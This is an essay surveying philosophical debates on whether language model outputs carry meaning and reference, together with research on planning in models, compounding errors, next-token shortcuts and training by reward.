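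In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) relies on the designers' intentions instead. This avoids attributing intentions to the model, but it makes meaning depend on plans that may have nothing to do with the text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine two teams that build the same model, one to measure the probabilities of sentences and the other to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful sentences.

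Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, she points to people who refer involuntarily and to children's command of language, and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name. Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's words have their standard meanings because they are connected to the linguistic community, even though the model has no intentionality of its own. Pepp's *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself. Human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second. On such views reference is very easy to achieve, and a parrot that had learned to say "Peano" would presumably also produce a name that refers to Peano.

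### Meaning borrowed from a library

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a library or a printing press, which can transmit other people's ideas without having any of its own. They call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and so does every printed copy of it. If a page of the biography blew into a broken photocopier and the machine copied it, the name on the copy would still refer to him.

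The difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would not count that as a sentence, because only luck put the words together. They then consider a program that takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The name comes from one human text and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves that structure.

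Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the property a model transmits is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by the conventions of the language. Their rough test is that a model should reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Language models very probably pass both parts.

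A photocopier responds to ink, not words, but it still prints words because it reliably reproduces them. A model that works with fragments of words can reliably reproduce words in the same way. This answers Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who doubt that tokens can inherit a word's history when many tokens are only fragments.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* would have the same weights and write the same text, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility at all. But a photocopier in a country where people spoke English* would also print the same pages as one in London, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because copying preserves the meaning of the original. They therefore need another reason to treat models differently,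 and the best one is that a model rearranges its sources far more than a photocopier does.

### Names that nobody had used before

A library can only pass on names that people have already used in writing, but a language model seems able to use a new name to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, though presumably no text in the training data uses it for him. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, so that both the names and the things named would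 be new.

They consider four places where human intentions might supply the reference:

- The people who rated the model's answers in post-training. But base models, which have had no post-training, could probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators, as with a thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has ever thought of. This runs into the case of the two teams.
- The user who wrote the prompt. But a program could have generated the same prompt at random, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
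- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but a reader could understand the same words equally well if the wind had written them in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald prefer the explanation that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An attribution must be simpler than the alternatives and give accurate predictions across many situations. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and predicts more. The intention attributed to GPT-4 predicts how it would answer further questions, such as whether Starlight had been a lawyer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models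 have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Other explanations are less ambitious. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could do this too. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the facts in the text. Pepp suggests a capacity for "basic reference", a way of having a particular thing in mind that doesn't require full beliefs or intentions. Looking inside a model could help decide between these explanations. Suppose its internal activity had already singled out Robespierre when it first wrote the new name, and changing that activity made it write facts about someone else. It would then be much more plausible that the model had a particular person in mind than if it had simply continued a story about the Revolution.

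### What follows from a sentence about Peano

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded to Bender and Koller in 2022 without relying on reference. They hold that meaning is inferential role and that people's writing is full of evidence about how concepts are related. Merrill and colleagues' entailment theorems support the second claim. A model that moves from "Peano was an Italian mathematician" to "Peano was Italian", and from there to "Peano was European", has learned part of these words' inferential role.

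This account is incomplete for names, however. Luke's inferences about "Peano" fit Gödel better than Peano, and people on Earth and Twin Earth make the same inferences about two different liquids. A role can therefore give a sentence some meaning without determining whom it is about. Piantadosi and Hill would not consider this fatal, because they deny that reference is the most important part of meaning.

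Another difficulty is holism. If a word's meaning depends on its place in the whole network, changing one connection could change every meaning in it. Luke believes that Peano proved incompleteness and his teacher doesn't, so they would mean different things by "Peano" and could hardly disagree about him. Likewise, correcting one fact in a model would slightly change the meaning of every word it produced. Defenders can say that only some connections matter, or that similar meanings are enough for communication, but they must then explain which connections matter or how similar the meanings need to be.

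The theory seems strongest for logical words. Plausibly, "and" means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for the sake of argument but deny that it helps the case for models. An AND gate, an electronic component whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, has the same structure without meaning "and". On their view, the rules give "and" a meaning only if A and B already stand for something true or false. Even the gate's logical interpretation isn't unique, since its behavior matches "and" if high voltage stands for true, but "or" if high voltage stands for false. A defender can reply that a model connects "and" with thousands of other expressions, while the gate does only one thing. Those connections make many interpretations less natural, but they don't by themselves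 give the model's sentences truth values.

Millière and Buckner also raise a doubt about whether a model infers anything at all. A system that has often seen "Curiosity killed the" followed by "cat" can produce "cat" by association, whereas a rule such as "if A then B; A; therefore B" works whatever A and B are about. Researchers can investigate which of these a model uses. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, a transformer trained on simple programs began with shallow shortcuts and later developed a general method for tracing the values of variables. Another study found a general circuit for syllogisms in language models, but what the models had learned about the world could override it. People, too, more readily accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion.

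Some philosophers might not accept even perfect rule-following as inference, because they hold that a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and can be criticised if they don't. Interventions on a model can show that one internal state leads to another by a general rule, but they can't show whether inference also requires this kind of commitment.

### What an internal state is for

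A third group of theories holds that an internal state represents what it has the function of tracking. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If catching flies, not bees, helped the frog's ancestors survive, the cell's activity has the function of tracking flies, and a response to a bee is a mistake. If the activity instead represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

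Training selects a language model's internal states by preserving those that lower the loss. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think that this process is enough like evolution to satisfy the theory, although they acknowledge that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world. Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction is a suitable objective for giving internal states the function of tracking anything outside the text.

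Tracking the facts could be a means of predicting text, just as tracking flies is a means of eating, but this does not answer Butlin's doubt where the text is wrong. If every article in the training data credited Peano with the incompleteness proof, a state that did the same would be doing exactly what training had selected it to do, and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would not be a mistake by the standard of prediction.

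Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that post-training can supply the missing standard. When people prefer accurate answers, training favours the internal states that help produce them. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, and the model misrepresents Peano if it attributes Gödel's proof to him. It follows that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to acquire such functions. A text-only model could acquire them through post-training, while a model that also accepted photographs might not if its developers trained it only to predict image codes.

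Two problems remain. First, raters reward what they believe to be accurate, so a rater who shared Luke's mistake would reinforce it. Second, Lederman and Mahowald think it implausible that post-training makes a radical difference to reference, because base models also write apparently meaningful sentences about Peano. The second problem is less serious if the two theories answer different questions, because the name "Peano" in a base model's output could borrow its reference from human writers even if nothing inside the model had the function of tracking Peano.

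This approach, unlike the causal theory of names, suggests a direct experiment, and Millière and Buckner describe one for grammar. If a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether a probe detects "plural" in the model's internal activity, then change that activity to "singular" and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, the mistake probably came from a false internal record. The same procedure could show whether the sentence about Peano came from a false record of who proved the theorem or merely from a learned pattern of wording. But researchers would still need a theory of function to call the record false.

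### Attributing beliefs and intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from what people ordinarily say about models. If someone asks a chatbot who proved that arithmetic is incomplete and it replies "Gödel", they will say it answered the question. Cappelen and Dever think such judgements are justified unless there is good reason to reject them, because people make them reliably and mean them literally. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as part of a wider set of beliefs and intentions, so people are justified in attributing those to the model too. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model can refer to Peano just as Luke can, and Kripke's condition does not prevent this.

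The way people ordinarily talk about models is weaker evidence than this argument needs. People also say that a chess program wants to control the centre, and may withdraw the remark if asked whether they mean it. Talk of a model's beliefs could be a useful pretence of the same kind. Goldstein and Levinstein instead check models against existing theories of mind. They argue that models do have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Models' behaviour in games suggests planning, but their answers can change with the wording of a prompt.

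Researchers have also looked for beliefs directly. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in work that Millière and Buckner describe, tested probes meant to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. Some did worse than chance on negated versions of statements like those they were trained on. They had probably learned to detect a superficial feature, such as whether a statement was the kind of simple positive sentence that appears on Wikipedia. This is a failure of the probes, so the model may still have beliefs that a better method would find.

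### Whether a model could have meaning of its own

Some sceptics do not accept that borrowed meaning is meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what readers find in a model's output "ersatz" meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. When a model writes that a bat is a flying mammal, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false. This explains how people can learn from output that strictly means nothing. But it explains the ants' track equally well, so it misses that the model's sentences, unlike the track, are usually true because of what people wrote about bats.

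Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs he can't read. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious model might lack meaning of its own, which would require beliefs that could be right or wrong by the model's own standards. Lederman and Mahowald could accept this whole story. An Egyptologist who read the copy would learn what the original scribe had written, so the signs still have their meaning even though the copier doesn't understand them.

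Krzanowski also rejects the idea that models inherit meaning from their training text. He argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense and could not tell it from meaningful text. Lederman and Mahowald use nearly the same thought as evidence for their view, since it implies that the quality of the output depends on the quality of the input. They are asking where a sentence's meaning comes from, while Krzanowski is asking whether the model grasps it.

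Lisa Miracchi Titus makes a more testable claim, that sensitivity to statistical properties explains models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. This may be true of only some behaviour. An explanation of Othello-GPT's predicted moves is better if it mentions the board than if it mentions only which moves tend to follow which, because researchers could edit the model's internal representation of the board and predict the result. No comparable experiment has isolated everything a large model has learned about Peano.

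### What more evidence could settle

If researchers knew exactly what every number in a model did, some of these disagreements would disappear and others would hardly change.

| Account | Verdict on "Peano" in the model's sentence | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain, no intention needed | It refers to Peano | Whether the model's use of the name really derives from people's use of it |
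| Causal chain, intention needed | It refers to him only if the model can intend to follow other people's usage | Whether internal states do the work of such an intention |
| Inferential role | It has some meaning, but its role alone doesn't pick out Peano | Whether the model follows general rules or only associations |
| Function | An internal state is about him if training selected it to track him | Which states post-training changed, and what it rewarded |
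| Interpretationism | It refers to him if beliefs and intentions best explain the output | Whether the model's answers about him are stable |

For the top row, the evidence is already nearly complete. Nobody disputes that models learned the name from people who were using it to refer to Peano. Pepp and Hattiangadi could therefore agree about every detail of the training and still disagree about whether the name refers to him when a model produces it. Their dispute is about what reference requires, and the way to make progress on it is to consider other cases, such as children, parrots and people talking in their sleep.

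Whether a model meets the requirement of an intention is partly a factual question, even on the sceptics' own terms. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to the things the belief is about and vary systematically with their properties. They define an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour, so a speaker need not think consciously about meaning. Probes and interventions are designed to find structures much like these. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that, because of how models are built and trained, any beliefs a model has would be about tokens. That claim would be harder to defend if an intervention on a model's internal record of Peano consistently changed what it wrote about him, in any wording and in several languages.

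## A planned rhyme, and training by reward after next-token prediction

People who write rhyming couplets often choose the second rhyme before they write the line that ends with it. A system that only found a likely next word would not look for a rhyme until it reached the end of the line. Couplets are therefore a useful test of the inference from "trained to predict the next token" to "only predicts the next token", which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

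### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised.

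The researchers had trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. It used 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced the features that had made "rabbit" likely back to the line break after "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyme had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

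When the researchers then suppressed the model's "rabbit" features, it wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". These changes had an effect only when made at the line break, and they altered the middle of the next line as well as its end. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving animal, so suppressing them removed the comparison.

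In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70% figure may be slightly high, since one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

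Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the imitation network misses some of the model's plans. The network also doesn't explain the model's attention. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, so the study shows that the model can plan a rhyme but not how often it does.

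### Looking for plans in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the study, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model. It had also been through post-training, so its planning might not come from next-token prediction. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with simpler tests on 23 open models of 1 billion to 32 billion weights, including base models.

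The researchers collected first lines that ended in ten different rhyming sounds. To push a model from one sound to another, they took the difference between its average activity at the end of lines with each sound, for example lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain". They enlarged this difference slightly and added it at a single position in a new poem. Before this change, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

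One test of whether a model writes towards its rhyme removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. Without the first line to rhyme with, the model should return to the original sound only if the rest of the second line leads there. All the models did so more often than chance. They also did so for lines written while the model was pushed towards a new sound, so the topic of the first line can't explain the result. Larger models scored higher, and post-trained models generally scored higher than base models. The base models' results suggest that next-token prediction can produce some planning without post-training.

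In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard and reached a more cautious conclusion. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. One test began "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to produce "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. When the researchers switched off its features for "accountant", it did worse at choosing "an".

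When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models settled on the rhyming sound early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that this shaped the wording of the line. They steered a model towards a new rhyme and let it write, but the wording it produced made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original wording did. However, they kept steering the model during this test, which may have made the rhyme so likely that the wording hardly mattered. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet, so their test could pick up weaker effects. Both groups found that most of the preparation for the rhyme happens near the end of the line, in phrases such as "in the night".

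*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests a similarly short range in written reasoning. A probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later ones. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such probes don't establish planning, since a probe could also predict the future output of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

Planning a few words ahead is enough to refute the claim that these models choose each word without regard to later ones. But training on next-token prediction may limit what a model can learn, and there are two well-known arguments that it does.

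### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". A slide from LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the reason as a formula:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, the chance that an answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun added that only a major redesign could fix this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the verdict in September 2025.

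The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before. LeCun conceded in an interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The formula also assumes that a wrong answer is never corrected later. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit in a formal version of the argument, where adding tokens to two texts can never bring them closer together. That is reasonable if the answer has to match a reference text exactly, but not if the model notices a mistake and recalculates, like the one that recounted the r's in "strawberry" until it settled on three.

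*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that most tokens are easy and that errors concentrate on a few key ones. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other 980 each have a 0.001% chance. The chance of a perfect answer is then 0.99²⁰ × 0.99999⁹⁸⁰, or 81%. But this chance still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens, so the concentration of errors helps less if long tasks contain many more key tokens.

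Errors are also not always independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. The researchers also point out that small gains in accuracy can multiply the number of steps a model completes. By LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and a model with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing 693.

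A system can reduce its error rate further by checking each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the researchers sampled several answers at every step of a puzzle with 20 disks and used a vote among them to choose one. The system completed more than a million steps without an error. Few real tasks divide so neatly into small steps, but the result rules out a general limit of the kind LeCun proposed.

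Evidence from longer and more varied work is harder to interpret. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 he concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, which would be evidence against LeCun's formula.

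*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the published success curves can't settle this. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, and it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task but never fails at easy ones. Its failure rate is 25% in the first hour but only 17% among the tasks still running in the second. The rate falls because many of the hard tasks have already ended in failure, even though no task has become safer. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to separate the two explanations.

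### A shortcut learned from correct answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think LeCun's argument misses a deeper problem. His formula describes a model that usually predicts the right next token but sometimes makes a mistake. A program that checks the output and goes back could correct those mistakes, but it could not help a model that had never learned to predict the right token. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple task in which a model fails to learn this.

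The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and it has to write the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the connections are 9→4, 7→3, 3→12 and 7→9, the centre is 7 and the goal is 4, the answer is 7, 9, 4. Working backwards from the goal is easy because only one connection leads into each point. Here, 4 comes from 9, and 9 comes from 7.

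In training, the model always receives the correct answer up to the point it has to predict. When it has to predict 4, it has already been given 9, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 9. It can get every point after the first by this shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The shortcut doesn't help with the first choice, between 3 and 9, which requires looking ahead to the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later points no longer pushes it to learn the backward method. It has to discover the whole method from the first choice alone, and a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing.

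The researchers trained several models on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the first point at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a wrong first point, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed in this way.

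Two changes support this explanation. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model had to write 4, 9, 7, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also replaced the correct answer in the input with a meaningless symbol, which makes the shortcut impossible. Most models then failed to learn anything, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to find the path. So the networks could solve the task, and ordinary next-token training had led them away from the solution.

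Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar affects fiction. A novelist may decide on a character's past before inventing the conflict that depends on it. A model that receives the conflict first can predict the later chapters without learning how the novelist planned them. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not test this, and a novel contains many more clues about what is coming than a shuffled list of numbers does.

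Later work has found several ways around the problem. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models succeed on the star when they are trained to predict several future tokens at once. It also describes a branching task where the shortcut doesn't work and ordinary next-token training begins to produce planning, though less of it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that also predicts its own next internal state solved every star tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) doesn't change the training objective but inserts information about later goals into the training text.

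The most surprising answer needs none of these changes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used one large star that stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise it. The training examples included every connection, in both directions, and the full paths to some of the end points. The model then had to find the paths to the others. On stars with up to 50,000 points, it chose the correct first point for unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when the researchers trained it on only the first point of each path.

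This worked because points on the same path had ended up with similar embeddings, even though the two ends of an unseen path had never occurred in the same example. The same arrangement appeared when the researchers trained the model only on single connections, so training on neighbouring pairs had produced information about distant ones. Models still can't solve the task when each example has a new graph, which was the original failure.

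### Training on the model's own attempts

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training does little to encourage planning because the training text always supplies the correct next word. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives "an" from the text, so it never has to continue from a mistaken "a". In training by reward, also called reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words. It writes a complete attempt, a program or a person scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

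In their simplest form, the two kinds of training differ as follows, where w is the model's weights, η is the step size, and ∇ is the direction of change that raises the quantity after it fastest.

| | Next-token prediction | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | People, in most cases | The model's own attempt, y |
| Change to the weights | w ← w + η ∇ log P(x) | w ← w + η (R − b) ∇ log P(y) |
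| What the change does | Makes the given text x more likely | Makes y more likely if R is above b, and less likely if R is below b |

R is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, often the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation. A program compares the answers with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 to the two correct attempts and 0 to the other six. The average is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm applies this factor to every token in the attempt, including the reasoning before the answer.

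Both rules adjust the probabilities of tokens, and if the baseline is zero, training by reward amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own successful attempts. The two rules still favour different models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) works out the minimum of the next-token loss for a path-finding task and finds that the model's probabilities then match the frequencies in the training data. If a third of the examples took a wrong turn, a perfect predictor would take it a third of the time, while a reward for reaching the goal favours a model that never takes it.

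*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses how training by reward can teach a model to show its working. In its toy task, the model multiplies a long list of 1s and −1s. Some training texts give only the answer, which is very hard to predict directly, and others work through the list step by step. Suppose a tenth of the model's attempts include the steps and are correct, and the rest are guesses that are right half the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 worked answers and 45 guesses earn a reward. If the model trains on those 55, worked answers make up 18% of its training text. Three more rounds raise this to 31%, 47% and 64%. The share grows because worked answers are correct more often than guesses, even though nobody has told the model to work step by step.

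Reward can select only from what a model already produces, and it may not remove a shortcut the model has learned. In *Q♯* (2025), researchers took a model that had learned the shortcut on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star and trained it further with REINFORCE, a standard method of training by reward. The model still found the right path no more often than it would have by choosing at random. The researchers think transformers have difficulty unlearning the shortcut.

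Once a model is trained by reward, "it only predicts the next token" no longer accurately describes even its training. The model writes its own attempts, so there is no existing text whose next token it could predict. It still produces one token at a time, but a person typing an answer also produces it one letter at a time.

### What a checked proof is evidence of

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the result. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had not been able to prove. LeCun's 2024 lecture listed mathematics among the things that language models are not good for, which is no longer true.

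A new proof can't be a copy of one in the training text. A long proof that passes the checker also contradicts LeCun's formula, at least for systems that can revise their work and try again. It is also strong evidence about inferential role, because to prove something about prime numbers, a model has to use "prime" so that the right things follow from it, over many steps and in combinations that nobody had written down. Someone who thinks understanding a mathematical term consists of using it this way has little reason left to deny that the model understands it.

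The proof is much weaker evidence about reference. The proof checker also handles "prime" correctly at every step, and few people would say that it knows what a prime number is. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematical terms refer to objects at all, so it is unclear what connection the model would be missing. Like Othello, mathematics consists largely of relations that can be fully described in text, so even proving every theorem about prime numbers would not settle whether a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

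### Concepts, facts and principles

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, two of the researchers who found the street map inside the taxi model, offer a way to describe such abilities without giving a single answer to whether a model understands. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they treat understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

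Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for the bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages, and photographs of it. It reached its highest activity only when the bridge was involved, so it was not just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Lindsey and colleagues found something similar for opposites. They took features for "small" and "hot" from English and replaced the first with the second in English, French and Chinese prompts. The model gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in each language.

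Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a clear case of tracking changes. To study how a model connects concepts, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also associated Dallas directly with Austin, so it used both a fact and a shortcut at once.

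Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly does well on new examples too, usually while its internal structure becomes simpler. We would expect this if the network had replaced its memorised answers with a rule.

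The evidence from large models is less clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5, which together give 95. The model used the same table entry to predict the year in a citation of a journal's 36th volume, where it had to add 36 to the year before the journal was founded. Using the entry in such different contexts takes much more than memorising sums. But when researchers asked how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1, because it had learned how people describe adding separately from its own method.

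Beckmann and Queloz accept that models mix such methods with cruder ones and that this differs from human thinking. Their definition is easier for a model to meet than Durt's, because connections inside a network are enough.

### A model of the corpus

In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that language models succeed because they model the collection of text they were trained on, not the human abilities that produced it. He doesn't rely on the redescription fallacy, which he considers too easy. By the same reasoning, he says, a computer does no linear algebra because it consists of logic gates, and people only move chemicals around.

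Klein's argument is about format, the way a system organises information and what it can do with it. A family tree has more structure than a shopping list, which has only one order, because a person can have several children and belong to several lines of descent. Klein argues that cognitive scientists have found that human language requires formats with more structure than a list. He thinks a transformer's changing internal state supports at most the structure of a list, so the model can't be using or modelling the human ability to use language.

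Klein allows that a transformer represents facts about grammar, which makes his claim hard to test by the usual methods. A photograph of a family tree contains the same information as the tree, but adding a cousin to the photograph doesn't rearrange the rest. Klein would therefore not accept a probe that reads out the structure of a sentence as evidence against his claim. Interventions are more of a challenge to him. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed its predicted moves to match, which is close to what he requires of a format. Othello-GPT also fits his own account of transformers rather well. He suggests that they learn shortcuts that reach the result of a long step-by-step process in far fewer steps, as Othello-GPT does when it works out the board.

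Klein doesn't regard his view as an insult to language models. He thinks language is partly a technology that lets people produce new sentences from old ones in the right context, and that models have learned to use it by different means. He published the paper as an unfinished draft and limits it to very simple models that predict the next token, taking his examples from OpenAI's first GPT. Those models have only their training text to model. A system trained by reward has also learned from attempts that no person wrote, which were selected because a program ran or a proof was valid. We couldn't work out from a description of the original text which of those attempts had succeeded.
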